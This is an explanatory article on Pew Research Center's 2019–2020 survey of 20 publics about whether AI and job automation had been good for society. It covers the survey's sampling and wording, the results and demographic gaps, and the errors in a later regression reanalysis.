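# Pew Research Center's 2019–2020 international survey questions on artificial intelligence and job automation

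## How the survey was done and what it asked

Pew Research Center is an American research organisation that runs opinion polls and takes no positions on policy. It is a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder. Between October 2019 and March 2020, it surveyed adults in 20 places about science, using a long questionnaire that included questions on trust in scientists, climate change, childhood vaccines and food safety. Interviewers also asked whether the development of artificial intelligence (AI) had mostly been a good or a bad thing for society (the AI question), and asked the same about using robots to do jobs that people used to do (the automation question).

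Funk, Tyson and colleagues at Pew reported on the survey in *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics*, published on 29 September 2020. The last of its four chapters covers AI and automation. On 15 December, Pew published a short article on just the two questions about these topics, *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence*.

Pew chose the 20 places because they all had what Funk and colleagues called "sizable or growing investments" in science and technology. The United States had long had the largest share of research spending, but Taiwan, South Korea and mainland China had been investing more, and forecasters expected China to match or overtake the United States. Pew wanted to know how people saw the place of science in society during this shift.

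Pew calls the 20 places it surveyed "publics" rather than "countries" because they include Taiwan. Nine are in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Czech Republic. Seven are in what Pew calls the Asia-Pacific: Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The other four are Brazil, Canada, Russia and the United States.

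The survey did not cover mainland China, Africa, the Middle East, or any of Latin America except Brazil, although Funk and colleagues cite China's research spending as background. The phrase "people globally" in the December article's title therefore overstates the survey's coverage.

### Who answered, and how Pew found them

Interviews ran from 1 October 2019 to 15 March 2020, according to Pew Research Center's data download page, *International Science Survey*. Funk and colleagues describe the survey as done before COVID-19 reached pandemic proportions, though interviewing ended four days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March.

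Interviewers met people face to face in Brazil, the Czech Republic, India, Poland and Russia, and telephoned them in the other 15 publics. They had finished in Taiwan by the end of November 2019. In *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, a reanalysis of the data, Rice and Wu (2025) count 32,330 adults. They wrongly describe the ​survey as a phone survey that started in December 2019.

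Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design* explains that Pew surveys by telephone where enough people have one for a representative sample, and in person elsewhere. For in-person surveys, the researchers randomly select large districts, then smaller areas within them, down to city blocks or villages. There, an interviewer either works from a random list of addresses or walks a set route and stops at regular intervals, for example at every fifth home, and then randomly selects one adult in the household. For telephone surveys, a computer dials random numbers. Pew interviewed people in person in India and by phone in Japan, so differences between the two countries' results may partly reflect the survey method.

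Kantar Public UK, Kantar Public Korea, Langer Research Associates and Abt Associates directed the interviews, according to the methodology page of Pew Research Center's *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics*. India had a sample of 3,175, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on a later Indian survey. Langer Research Associates reports nearly 14,000 interviews in nine publics (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and the United Kingdom), or roughly 1,500 in each. Taiwan had 1,562. Subtracting these from the survey's total leaves about 1,500 for each of the other nine publics, so India's sample was about twice the usual size.

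Pew Research Center has published its full sample design for Taiwan, which serves as an example here. Half the sample came from landline numbers and half from mobile numbers. On landline calls, the interviewer randomly chose one adult in the household. On mobile calls, the interviewer surveyed whoever answered, if that person was 18 or older. Interviewers tried up to seven times to complete an interview. All interviews were in Mandarin.

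Pew then weighted the answers to make each sample match the population. If a sample has too many graduates, for example, each graduate's answers count for a little less. In Taiwan, Pew weighted by gender, age, education and region, and adjusted for each person's chance of being selected. Weighting makes a sample more representative but less precise, and the design effect measures this loss of precision. Taiwan's design effect is 1.68, so its 1,562 interviews carry about as much information as 930 from a simple random sample.

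Pew gives Taiwan's margin of error as 3.2 percentage points. The standard formula for 95% confidence, applied to an answer that half the sample gives, reproduces it:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{1.68 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1562}} \approx 0.032$$

The margin of error for Taiwan is 3.2 points; without the design effect it would be 2.5. If Pew repeated the survey many times in the same way, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.2 points of what it would get by interviewing every adult in Taiwan. So when 66% of the Taiwanese sample answered "good" on the AI question, the figure for the population was probably between 63% and 69%. When two publics are compared, both samples have error, so two samples like Taiwan's have to differ by about 4.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Many of the gaps between publics listed next to each other in Pew's tables are smaller than that.

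For India, the same formula gives a margin of error of 1.7 points before any design effect. The real margin is wider because people in the same village or city block tend to resemble one another, so an extra interview next door adds less information than one across the country.

These calculations don't account for people who hung up, people in Taiwan who don't speak Mandarin, or phrases that sound more positive in one language than in another. Pew's international surveys also exclude adults living in institutions, according to the general rules in Pew Research Center's *International Surveys* (2021).

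### The wording

The two questions followed the same template. Interviewers began with "Consider all the advantages and disadvantages of" and named a development, then asked, "Overall would you say this has mostly been a good thing or a bad ..." Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire International Science Survey 2019-2020* (2020) gives the wording and the answers from all 20 publics.

The automation question was about "using robots to automate many jobs humans have done in the past". The AI question was about "the development of artificial intelligence", which interviewers explained as "computer systems designed to imitate human behaviors".

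Interviewers read out two choices, good and bad. Some respondents volunteered "both" or "neither" instead, and interviewers had a separate code for each, marked "DO NOT READ". Someone who thought AI had done equal amounts of good and harm therefore had to say so without being offered that option. A final code covered everyone who didn't know or refused to answer.

Most people won't volunteer an answer that interviewers don't read aloud. On the AI question, 4% of the American sample volunteered "both". Earlier in the questionnaire, interviewers had asked the same sample whether developments in science had had a mostly positive effect on society, a mostly negative one, or equal positive and negative effects. They read the middle option aloud, and 53% of the Americans chose it. Some of the gap may come from the difference in subject rather than the wording, but the pattern holds everywhere.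 The lowest share choosing "equal" on science was 26%, in India, and the highest share volunteering "both" on AI was 23%, in Poland.

Interviewers also didn't offer an answer for people with no real opinion on AI, and 4% of Americans said they didn't know or refused to answer. On genetically modified food, interviewers offered the option of not knowing enough to say, and 33% of Americans chose it. It is hard to believe that Americans in 2019 were so much surer about AI than about food. The "good" and "bad" shares on the AI and job automation questions must include many people who were lukewarm, torn or guessing, and neither question asked how strongly they held their view.

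The interview method may also matter here. Poland and the Czech Republic, where interviews were in person, had the two highest shares of people answering "both" on AI, but Brazil, also surveyed in person, had one of the lowest.

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports a survey from the same period that offered more answer choices than Pew's. It asked people in eight countries, seven of which Pew also surveyed, how AI would affect society in the long run. Of the respondents, 41% said it would be good or bad depending on what happens, 12% expected roughly equal amounts of good and bad, and 29% expected it to be mostly good. In South Korea, no more than 23% chose "mostly good", while 69% answered "good" in Pew's survey. The two questions differ in tense as well as in answer choices, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. Pew's 69% does not show that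 South Koreans were confident about AI's future, because Pew's question did not ask about that.

Pew used the phrase "has mostly been", which limits the question to effects so far. A person who thought AI had been useful up to 2019 but would be a disaster by 2040 should have answered "good". Pew also asked about the effect on society, so a warehouse worker could approve of robots in general while dreading that one would take their own job.

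The survey's definition of AI is oddly narrow because it rests on imitating human behaviour. It covers chatbots and humanoid robots but arguably not the software that decides which posts appear in a news feed, even though Pew Research Center gave social media algorithms as an example of AI when it published the results. Some respondents will have used the interviewer's definition, and others will have relied on what "artificial intelligence" already meant to them, perhaps from films. Hardly any can have been thinking of a general-purpose chatbot like today's, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022.

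The automation question was only about robots, so as worded it did not cover a bank that replaces its clerks with software. The phrase about jobs that humans have done in the past also drew attention to lost work, while respondents had to think of the advantages, such as cheaper goods and less drudgery, on their own.

Earlier questions may also have influenced people's answers. The printed questionnaire lists robots first, AI second, and the government's space programme third. If interviewers kept to that order, everyone had just thought about machines taking jobs when AI came up. Rice and Wu note that Pew randomised the order of institutions in a question about trust, but the printed questionnaire has no such note for the three technologies, so an order effect is possible. According to the questionnaire's numbering, respondents had also already rated their own public's technological achievements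 and judged whether government spending on research was worthwhile, which may have made some of them more inclined to approve.

### From 20 publics to one figure

Pew sums up the 20 publics with a median, the middle value when the percentages are in order. With 20 publics, the median is halfway between the 10th and 11th values. On the AI question, the 10th-highest share answering "good" is 53% (Brazil and Malaysia tie for ninth and tenth) and the 11th is 52% (Russia), so the median is 52.5%, which rounds to the 53% that Pew published. Pew's median for its nine European publics, 47%, is Germany's result, because a group with an odd number of members has a single middle value.

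The 53% is the median of the 20 publics' results, not a share of their combined population. Each public counts equally, so India, which had about half of that population, has the same weight as Singapore, which had fewer than six million people. If India's share had been 97% instead of 67%, the median would still have been 53%.

Finding the median for "bad" means sorting the publics again by the share who gave that answer. This puts different publics in the middle, the Czech Republic (36%) and Russia (30%), so the median is 33%. No public answered 53% "good" and 33% "bad". To measure how far a typical public leaned towards "good", one can subtract the "bad" share from the "good" share in each public and take the median of the results, which is 12 points. Subtracting one median from the other gives 20 points, which overstates the lean.

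## What the 20 publics answered

In every one of the 20 publics except France, more people called the development of AI good for society than bad. People were less positive about robots taking over jobs. More called it bad than good in seven publics, including Brazil, where the gap was 35 percentage points.

The table combines the answers Pew Research Center published for the two questions. The net balance is the share answering "good" minus the share answering "bad", in percentage points. Pew published whole percentages, so a net balance can be off by a point. The table leaves out volunteered answers and people who gave no opinion.

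| Public | AI: good (%) | AI: bad (%) | AI: net balance | Automation: good (%) | Automation: bad (%) | Automation: net balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 72 | 16 | +56 | 61 | 25 | +36 |
| South Korea | 69 | 22 | +47 | 62 | 28 | +34 |
| India | 67 | 12 | +55 | 47 | 27 | +20 |
| Taiwan | 66 | 20 | +46 | 62 | 22 | +40 |
| Japan | 65 | 18 | +47 | 68 | 17 | +51 |
| Spain | 60 | 26 | +34 | 37 | 50 | −13 |
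| Sweden | 60 | 24 | +36 | 66 | 21 | +45 |
| Italy | 57 | 28 | +29 | 42 | 41 | +1 |
| Brazil | 53 | 39 | +14 | 29 | 64 | −35 |
| Malaysia | 53 | 44 | +9 | 45 | 51 | −6 |
| Russia | 52 | 30 | +22 | 54 | 30 | +24 |
| Australia | 49 | 39 | +10 | 44 | 47 | −3 |
| Netherlands | 48 | 46 | +2 | 51 | 44 | +7 |
| Germany | 47 | 43 | +4 | 48 | 43 | +5 |
| United States | 47 | 44 | +3 | 41 | 50 | −9 |
| Canada | 46 | 43 | +3 | 47 | 44 | +3 |
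| United Kingdom | 46 | 44 | +2 | 44 | 47 | −3 |
| Czech Republic | 43 | 36 | +7 | 50 | 28 | +22 |
| Poland | 38 | 28 | +10 | 51 | 21 | +30 |
| France | 37 | 47 | −10 | 35 | 49 | −14 |

On the automation question, the medians were 48% "good" and 42% "bad", compared with 53% and 33% on AI. Only four publics were mildly favourable, as the automation medians suggest: the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and Italy, where "good" led by 7 points or less. "Good" led by 20 points or more in Japan, Sweden, Taiwan, Singapore, South Korea, Poland, Russia, the Czech Republic and India. "Bad" led in the remaining seven.

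Funk and colleagues also give medians by region. On AI, a median of about two-thirds in the Asia-Pacific answered "good" and 20% answered "bad", while a median of 47% in Europe answered "good". On automation, the medians answering "good" were 61% in the Asia-Pacific and 48% in Europe.

The Asia-Pacific median for automation depends heavily on Singapore. In four of the region's seven publics, between 61% and 68% of respondents answered "good", compared with between 44% and 47% in the other three (India, Malaysia and Australia). Singapore's 61% is the median, and the next result down is India's 47%, so without Singapore the median would have been about 55%. European results on AI also varied widely around the median of 47%, from 37% in France to 60% in Spain and Sweden.

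Funk and colleagues cite a November 2019 survey by Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, as background to the mixed European answers. About four in ten Europeans worried about situations where nobody is clearly responsible, such as an accident caused by a driverless car. Half thought AI could improve medical care.

### Eight majorities or eleven

In eleven publics, more than 50% answered "good" to the AI question, but Funk and colleagues count majorities in only eight. They don't explain why they leave out Brazil (53%), Malaysia (53%) and Russia (52%). The likely reason is Pew Research Center's rule that its writers may call a result a majority only if it exceeds 50% by more than the margin of error. In Pew's example, with a margin of 3 points, 54% qualifies and 51% does not.

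Pew interviewed 1,650 Malaysians, according to OpenGov Asia, a news site about technology in government. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of 2.4 points, which would keep the likely range around Malaysia's 53% above half the population. But Pew's samples are less precise than that. If Malaysia's design effect was the same as Taiwan's, the margin was 3.1 points and the range starts at 49.9%, just below half. With about 1,500 interviews each and the same design effect, Brazil and Russia would have margins of about 3.3 points, and their ranges would also extend below 50%. Their real margins were probably wider, since interviewers there went door to door in selected neighbourhoods.

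Funk and colleagues treat other results the same way. They count 17 publics in which a majority rated the health benefits of childhood vaccines as high. To reach 17, they must have included India and Japan, at 55%, and left out France and Malaysia, at 52%. They also described the 53% of Swedes who said the European Space Agency's programme had been good for society as "about half". The margin of error is almost certainly why they counted eight majorities on AI.

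The count is correct under Pew's rule, but readers could easily misread it to mean that the other 12 publics disliked AI. Pew's December article makes this more likely by describing most places outside Asia as falling "short of a majority". A public can fall short of a majority and still lean heavily towards "good" if enough people give neither answer. "Good" led "bad" by 22 points in Russia but by only 2 in the Netherlands, where the share answering "good" was 4 points lower.

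Almost the same share of people in Malaysia and Russia answered "good" on AI, but 44% answered "bad" in Malaysia, compared with 30% in Russia. Pew Research Center's descriptions of the two publics reflect this difference. *Public Views About Science in Malaysia* describes "mixed views" of AI and automation, while *Public Views About Science in Russia* describes views of both that "tilt positive".

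A net balance has a larger margin of error than a single share, because each person who switches from "good" to "bad" lowers one share and raises the other. For a sample like Taiwan's with the American answers on AI, 47% "good" and 44% "bad", the margin is:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{1.68 \times \frac{0.47 + 0.44 - (0.47 - 0.44)^2}{1562}} \approx 0.061$$

A net balance within about 6 points of zero could be a tie. On AI, the balances in Germany, Canada, the United States, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom fall within that range. The other 14 positive balances are too large to attribute to chance, though the Czech Republic's is only just large enough. France's negative balance of 10 points is also too large to attribute to chance.

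On automation, more people answered "bad" than "good" in seven of the 20 publics. The difference is clear in Brazil, France, Spain and the United States, but Australia, the United Kingdom and Malaysia could be ties. Brazil, at 64%, is the only public where a clear majority answered "bad" on either question.

### When people wouldn't choose

Poland has a better net balance on AI ("good" minus "bad") than the United States, at +10 against +3. A smaller share of Poles than Americans answered "good" (38% against 47%), but a much smaller share answered "bad" (28% against 44%). Ranking the publics by net balance instead of by the share answering "good" moves Poland from 19th place to a tie for 11th with Australia, and the Netherlands from 13th to a tie for 18th.

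In Poland, 23% of respondents volunteered "both" and another 11% answered "neither" or gave no opinion. We can't know what the people who answered "both" would have chosen if interviewers had pressed them. If all of them had picked "good", Poland's "good" share would have been 61%, higher than Spain's or Sweden's. If all had picked "bad", its "bad" share would have been 51%, the highest of any public. Pew's main chart leaves these people out, although Poland's place in the ranking depends on how they are counted.

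In Malaysia, by contrast, 97% of respondents called AI either "good" or "bad". With so few other answers, both shares were higher than Australia's (53% against 49% for "good", and 44% against 39% for "bad"), but the two countries' net balances were nearly equal.

In-person interviewing can't fully explain why Poles and Czechs so often volunteered "both", since only 3% of Brazilians, who were also interviewed in person, gave that answer about AI. On automation, "both" was more common in Italy (14%), where Pew interviewed by telephone, than in Russia (9%), where it did not.

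When interviewers asked about space programmes, 14% of Poles and 13% of Czechs volunteered "both", and no other public went above 5%. The subject of AI therefore doesn't explain the two countries' higher rates either. The cause could be a habit of speech, the translation, or interviewers who accepted "both" more readily, but Pew's results don't show which.

In their reanalysis, Rice and Wu dropped everyone who didn't answer "good" or "bad" (14.2% of the respondents) and recalculated the percentages. India then ranks first on AI, with 84.5% "good", ahead of Singapore with 82.7%, because so few Indians answered "bad". France remains last, with 43.4%.

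Rice and Wu report an overall figure of 65% "good", compared with Pew's 53%. The figures differ because they dropped undecided respondents and pooled the rest, so India's large sample counted for more, whereas Pew reported the median of the 20 publics. Rice and Wu also describe the 65% as people who called AI a "somewhat or very good thing", but the question did not include those options.

Some of Rice and Wu's results for single publics don't match Pew's. With the undecided dropped from Pew's published figures, 58% in Poland and 52% in the United States answered "good". Rice and Wu have 53.9% for Poland and 56.3% for the United States, which reverses the order. Rounding can't explain gaps of about four points. The likely cause is that Rice and Wu counted every respondent equally instead of applying Pew's weights. Telephone samples often contain too many graduates, who tended to like AI more,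 and Rice and Wu's figures are higher than Pew's in 12 of the 15 publics surveyed by phone. In the five surveyed in person, their figures are the same or lower. Pew's weighted figures are better for describing a whole population.

### AI and automation are not one attitude

Pew reported the two questions together, and the December article describes opinion on both as mixed. Some publics answered them alike. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Sweden were strongly favourable on both, and France was negative on both. In Canada, Germany and Russia, the "good" shares on the two questions differ by no more than 2 points.

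Elsewhere the answers come apart. These publics had the largest differences in the share answering "good":

| Public | AI: good (%) | Automation: good (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 53 | 29 | +24 |
| Spain | 60 | 37 | +23 |
| India | 67 | 47 | +20 |
| Italy | 57 | 42 | +15 |
| Poland | 38 | 51 | −13 |
| Singapore | 72 | 61 | +11 |

Pew Research Center's *Public Views About Science in Brazil* calls Brazilian opinion on automation "far more negative" than on AI. The same people answered both questions, so at least 24% of Brazilians called AI good without calling automation good. The share would be higher if some called automation good but not AI. In Poland, at least 13% called automation good without calling AI good. More people also called automation good than AI in the Czech Republic (by 7 percentage points) and Sweden (by 6).

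Across all 20 publics, the correlation between the two net balances is 0.63, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. A public's view of AI therefore helps predict its view of automation, but the prediction will often be badly wrong. Averaging the two balances into a single score for "attitude to technology" would hide large differences between publics. Brazil would score about −11 and France about −12, although Brazilians leaned towards "good" on AI by 14 points and the French towards "bad" by 10.

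Worry about jobs may explain the difference, since only the automation question mentioned jobs. Another survey question, which asked people to compare their own economy with those of other nations, offers some support for this. Brazilians (67%), Italians (58%) and Spaniards (49%) were the most likely to call theirs below average, and these are three of the four publics with the largest difference in AI's favor. In Poland and the Czech Republic, fewer than one in five did so. But India and Russia don't fit this pattern. India had a 20-point difference, though only 19% called the economy below average. In Russia, 40% called it below average, yet the two "good" shares were almost equal. The state of the economy can therefore explain at most part of the difference.

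### What people expected from automation in 2018

Pew asked respondents for an overall verdict on job automation but not for their reasons. In an earlier survey, it had asked what people thought automation would do. *In Advanced and Emerging Economies Alike, Worries About Job Automation* (Wike and Stokes, 2018) reports the answers from ten countries, six of which were also in the later survey. Pew interviewed 9,670 people in nine of the countries between April and August 2018 and took the American figures from its surveys of 2015 to 2017.

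Large majorities in all ten countries thought that within 50 years robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work now done by humans. Interviewers then asked people whether each of four results would be likely in their country if this became possible. For the six countries in both surveys, the table shows the share answering "likely" alongside the later opinion of automation.

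| Country | Hard for ordinary people to find jobs, 2018 (%) | Much worse inequality, 2018 (%) | Much more efficient economy, 2018 (%) | New, better-paying jobs, 2018 (%) | Automation "good", 2019–20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 74 | 83 | 74 | 35 | 68 |
| Poland | 75 | 67 | 61 | 37 | 51 |
| Canada | 80 | 79 | 45 | 47 | 47 |
| Italy | 75 | 63 | 33 | 24 | 42 |
| United States | not asked | 76 | 43 | 25 | 41 |
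| Brazil | 83 | 80 | 47 | 37 | 29 |

(The American figures for inequality, efficiency and new jobs come from 2017, and the wording on the last two differed slightly.)

Japan had the highest share calling automation good in 2019–20, even though the Japanese were worried about it. In answer to earlier questions, about three-quarters expected ordinary people to have a hard time finding jobs, 83% expected much worse inequality (a higher share than in Brazil), and only 35% expected better-paying new jobs. Japan stood out for the 74% who expected a much more efficient economy. Poland came second both on efficiency and in the share calling automation good. People in these two countries seem to have expected the same harms as everyone else but a larger benefit.

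That reading needs caution because it rests on only six countries and compares different questions put to different people. The 2018 questions were about a future in which robots and computers do much of the work humans do, while the later question was about what robots had done so far.

Brazil's low rating of automation is harder to explain. Only 29% of Brazilians called automation good. Funk and colleagues follow this figure with the 2018 results, in which 83% of Brazilians expected jobs to be harder to find and 80% expected inequality to get worse. These expectations don't seem to explain the rating, because Canadians gave nearly the same answers on jobs, inequality and efficiency, and 47% of them called automation good. Canadians were, however, 10 points more likely than Brazilians to expect better-paying new jobs.

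## Which people were more favourable

In most of the places surveyed, men and people with more education were more likely to call AI good. Younger people were also more likely to do so in half of them. Gender and education mattered at least as much for views on automation, but age usually made little difference. Political views had little to do with either answer.

### Gender

Pew Research Center reported in December 2020 that men were significantly more likely than women to call AI good in 15 of the 20 publics. In Japan, 73% of men and 56% of women did so, and in the United States, 53% of men and 40% of women did. Funk and colleagues found a similar gap in South Korea, with 77% of men and 61% of women calling AI good.

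Some of the gaps between men and women were wider on automation than on AI. In the United States, 52% of men and 31% of women called automation good, a 21-point gap, compared with 13 points on AI. The figures for men and women were 62% and 41% in the Netherlands and 58% and 38% in Germany.

Women were also warier of several other technologies in the same survey. In 12 publics, they were more likely than men to consider genetically modified food unsafe. In Sweden, support for expanding nuclear power was 31 percentage points higher among men than among women. The gender gap on AI may therefore have more to do with caution about technology in general than with AI.

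### Age

Pew divided each public's sample at its median age and compared the two halves. The younger half was more likely to call AI good in 10 publics. In Malaysia the older half was more likely to do so, by 57% to 49%. The other nine publics showed no clear difference. This is a coarse way to compare ages, since the average respondent was 48 and the younger half must often have included people in their forties.

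Pew's percentages for each group also include people who gave no opinion. If older people more often say they don't know, a smaller share of them will answer "good" even if no more of them disapprove. Pew published only the "good" shares for each group, so we can't tell how much this matters, but it may well matter. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in a later Pew survey of 25 countries, older people were less likely to answer in many countries, and people with less education were less likely to answer in several.

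That later survey asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. In most of the countries surveyed, people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be more concerned than excited. The gap was wide in Greece, at 59% to 18%. It was small in the US and has since largely closed. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans under 30 are more concerned than excited, about the same share as among people over 65. Pew's 2019–20 age gaps are therefore a poor guide to what young Americans think now.

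### Education and science courses

"More education" in Pew's comparisons means at least some education after secondary school, except in Brazil and India, where it means completing secondary school. The Netherlands had the largest gap on AI, with 61% of people with more education and 43% of those with less answering "good". The median gap on automation across the 20 publics was 15 points.

Pew also asked people how many science courses they had taken and split the more educated group at three courses. The table shows, for eight of the publics, the share who called automation good.

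| Public | Less education (%) | More education (%) | More education, 0–2 science courses (%) | More education, 3 or more science courses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 38 | 65 | 60 | 73 |
| Netherlands | 44 | 68 | 64 | 75 |
| United States | 29 | 49 | 39 | 56 |
| Germany | 46 | 64 | 56 | 73 |
| Sweden | 62 | 74 | 72 | 80 |
| Japan | 64 | 75 | 72 | 79 |
| Brazil | 26 | 32 | 27 | 38 |
| India | 50 | 42 | 42 | 43 |

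Italy had the largest education gap, at 27 points. But education made less difference than where people lived. Among Brazilians who had finished secondary school and taken at least three science courses, 38% approved of automation, compared with 62% of Swedes with less education.

India is the only place surveyed where people with more education were less likely to call automation good. More educated Indians were, however, more likely than other Indians to approve of the country's space programme (83% against 71%) and to think government spending on research worthwhile (82% against 73%). They were less likely to think it safe to eat produce grown with pesticides (14% against 22%). Funk and colleagues do not explain why India differs on automation.

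Among people with more education, those who had taken three or more science courses were more favourable to automation in 13 publics. The number of courses made hardly any difference to views of AI. Any tendency for men to take more science courses can't fully explain the gap on automation, because men were also more favourable to AI, so the same tendency should have produced a gap there too.

### Politics

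In 14 of the publics, Pew asked people to place themselves on a left–right scale. In most of them, people on the left and right gave similar answers about both AI and automation. In Europe, people who liked a right-wing populist party also held much the same views on automation as everyone else.

At the time, the left and right were less divided over AI than over some other subjects in the survey. In the United States, 62% of people on the left had a lot of trust in scientists, compared with about 20% on the right, and views of climate change split along similar lines. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier studies, does cite evidence that liberals are more positive about AI than conservatives, but it adds that few researchers have looked into the question.

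### Holding other things equal

Pew compared groups on one characteristic at a time (or two, for education and science courses), but these characteristics are often related. For example, young people tend to have spent longer in education, so a gap between young and old may partly reflect differences in education.

Rice and Wu tried to separate these influences for the AI question with a logistic regression, a method that estimates how each characteristic relates to an answer when the others stay the same. The method works with odds. If a person has a 60% chance of answering "good", the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The model adds up a contribution from each characteristic to get the logarithm of the odds:

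$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_{\text{public}} + 0.54\,(\text{view of science}) + 0.51\,(\text{trust}) + 0.43\,(\text{man}) + \dots$$

Here *p* is the chance of answering "good", *a* is a constant, and each public has its own *b*. Raising *e* to the power of a characteristic's coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor that multiplies the odds when that characteristic goes up by one step. The odds ratio for the view of science is $e^{0.54}$, or about 1.72.

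| Characteristic | What one step means | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| View of science | From "mostly negative" to "equal", or from "equal" to "mostly positive" | 1.72 |
| Trust in institutions | One point on a four-point scale, averaged over five institutions | 1.66 |
| Gender | Man instead of woman | 1.53 |
| Research spending | Thinks it worthwhile | 1.39 |
| Education | One unit on a rescaled measure | 1.15 |
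| Rating of science news | One point on a four-point scale | 1.12 |
| Seeing science news | One point on a four-point scale | 1.09 |
| Age | One year | 1.00 |
| Religiousness | One unit on a rescaled measure | 0.84 |

An odds ratio of 1.53 means that a man's odds of answering "good" were 1.53 times those of a woman who matched him on everything else. This does not make him 53% more likely to give that answer. If she had a 60% chance of answering "good", her odds would be 1.5 and his would be 1.5 × 1.53, or about 2.3, which is a 70% chance. If her chance were 85%, his would be 90%.

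The steps differ in size, so the ratios don't rank the characteristics by importance. The five institutions were the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders. A full step on trust means, for instance, moving from "not too much" to "some" for all five, and most people were less than a full step from the average. Trust in business leaders had the strongest association with approval of AI, while trust in the military had none.

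Rice and Wu also ran the regression in each public separately. Views of science had a statistically significant association with approval of AI in 19 publics, trust in 17 and gender in 13. In Japan, where Pew found a 17-point gender gap, the odds ratio for men was 1.36, which was not significant. Much of that gap probably came from differences in other characteristics, or from women more often declining to choose. In India, the ratio for men was 0.99, so there was no sign of a gender difference. More educated Indians had lower odds of calling AI good (0.86), which matches the reversal Pew found on automation.

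### Why age almost disappears

Pew found that younger people were more favourable to AI in 10 publics, yet Rice and Wu conclude that age has essentially no effect. Part of the discrepancy arises because their odds ratio of 1.00 is for a one-year difference in age. In a separate analysis, they found that each extra year lowers the chance of answering "good" by about 0.1 percentage points, so a 65-year-old would be about 4 points less likely to give that answer than an otherwise similar 25-year-old. That difference is small, but half the size of the one they found between men and women.

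Controlling for other characteristics explains more of the difference. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates approve of AI, regardless of age, and half of younger people but a quarter of older people are graduates. Then 50% of younger people and 45% of older people approve. A simple comparison shows a gap of 5 points, but a regression that includes education correctly shows that age has no effect of its own.

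A regression can also remove a real effect of age. If growing up with computers makes people think better of science, and they like AI for that reason, then age does matter, but comparing only people with the same view of science will hide its effect. Pew's figures are the right ones for finding out whether young people approved more, while Rice and Wu's are better for testing whether age matters among people who are otherwise alike.

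Pooling the publics also obscures differences in how approval varied with age. In the separate regressions, approval fell with age in Australia, the Czech Republic, Japan, Poland and the United Kingdom, and rose with it in Malaysia. The Malaysian odds ratio of 1.02 per year of age means that a 40-year age difference multiplies the odds of approval by about 2.2.

### How much depended on place

Where people lived accounted for 6.7% of the variation in their answers when considered alone, and about 5% once Rice and Wu included the other factors. Everything they measured accounted for about 14%. They say individual characteristics explained nearly twice as much as place, but the two explain about the same amount if the variation they share is credited to place.

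Publics can differ greatly even when place accounts for only five per cent of the variation in answers. If half of all people lived where 78% approved of AI and the other half where 55% did, place would account for only about 6% of the variation, because both halves would include many people giving each answer.

Those two percentages are the averages for two clusters that Rice and Wu found when they grouped publics with similar opinions. The favourable cluster contains India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Italy and Sweden. The other contains Malaysia, Australia, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Spain is missing from both lists, apparently by mistake. It had the same share of favourable answers as Sweden (73.5%), so it presumably belongs in the favourable cluster. Rice and Wu recommend different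 policies for "the two international regions", but the clusters are not regions, since the favourable one includes both Asian and European publics.

The model is not much use for predicting one person's opinion. It classified 70.2% of answers correctly, compared with about 66% for guessing "good" for everyone. In India, the model did no better than that guess.

### Problems with the analysis

Rice and Wu describe a sample of 32,330, but their regression uses only 22,397 people. It leaves out those who gave no good-or-bad answer on AI and another 5,300 who hadn't answered one of the other questions. It keeps about 90% of the Malaysian sample but only 53% of the Indian sample. The people who remained had answered every question used in the regression, and their views may differ from those of the people left out.

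The education measure probably contains an error. Rice and Wu say they rescaled education within each public, which should give an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, but they report an average of 0.24, a standard deviation of 1.52 and a maximum of 8. Leaving the American answers as raw codes from 1 to 8 and rescaling the rest would produce roughly those figures.

Such a slip would also explain why, with other factors held equal, every other public comes out more favourable to AI than the United States. Even France does, although it came last in Rice and Wu's own percentages. If the slip occurred, the odds ratios for place, which all use the United States as the baseline, are about twice as high as they should be. The highest reported ratio is Taiwan's, at 7.36. The ratios for science, trust and gender would change little.

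The mistake of treating the whole survey as a phone survey matters for the results on place, because each public had only one interview method and the regression can't separate the effect of place from that of method. Rice and Wu also list political ideology among the things Pew didn't ask about, but Pew did ask about it in 14 publics, where they could have tested it.

The study's most solid result is that people who approved of science were more likely to approve of AI. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, found the same pattern in newer World Values Survey data from 24 countries, where people were asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer overall and one of the leading predictors in every country, including Kenya, Egypt and Bangladesh, which Pew's survey did not cover.

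Neither study shows that thinking well of science causes people to approve of AI. Most people regard AI as a product of science, so the two questions partly measure the same opinion. A generally hopeful person might answer both favourably, and someone impressed by AI might think better of science as a result. Rice and Wu recommend that schools and other institutions provide more information about AI to reduce uncertainty, but a one-time survey can't show whether that would change anyone's mind.

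## How far the contrast between Asian and Western publics holds

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were more favourable than most Western publics to both AI and job automation. Beyond those four, the contrast is inconsistent. India matched them on AI but not on automation, Malaysia was divided on both, and Sweden's answers were much more like Taiwan's than the United Kingdom's.

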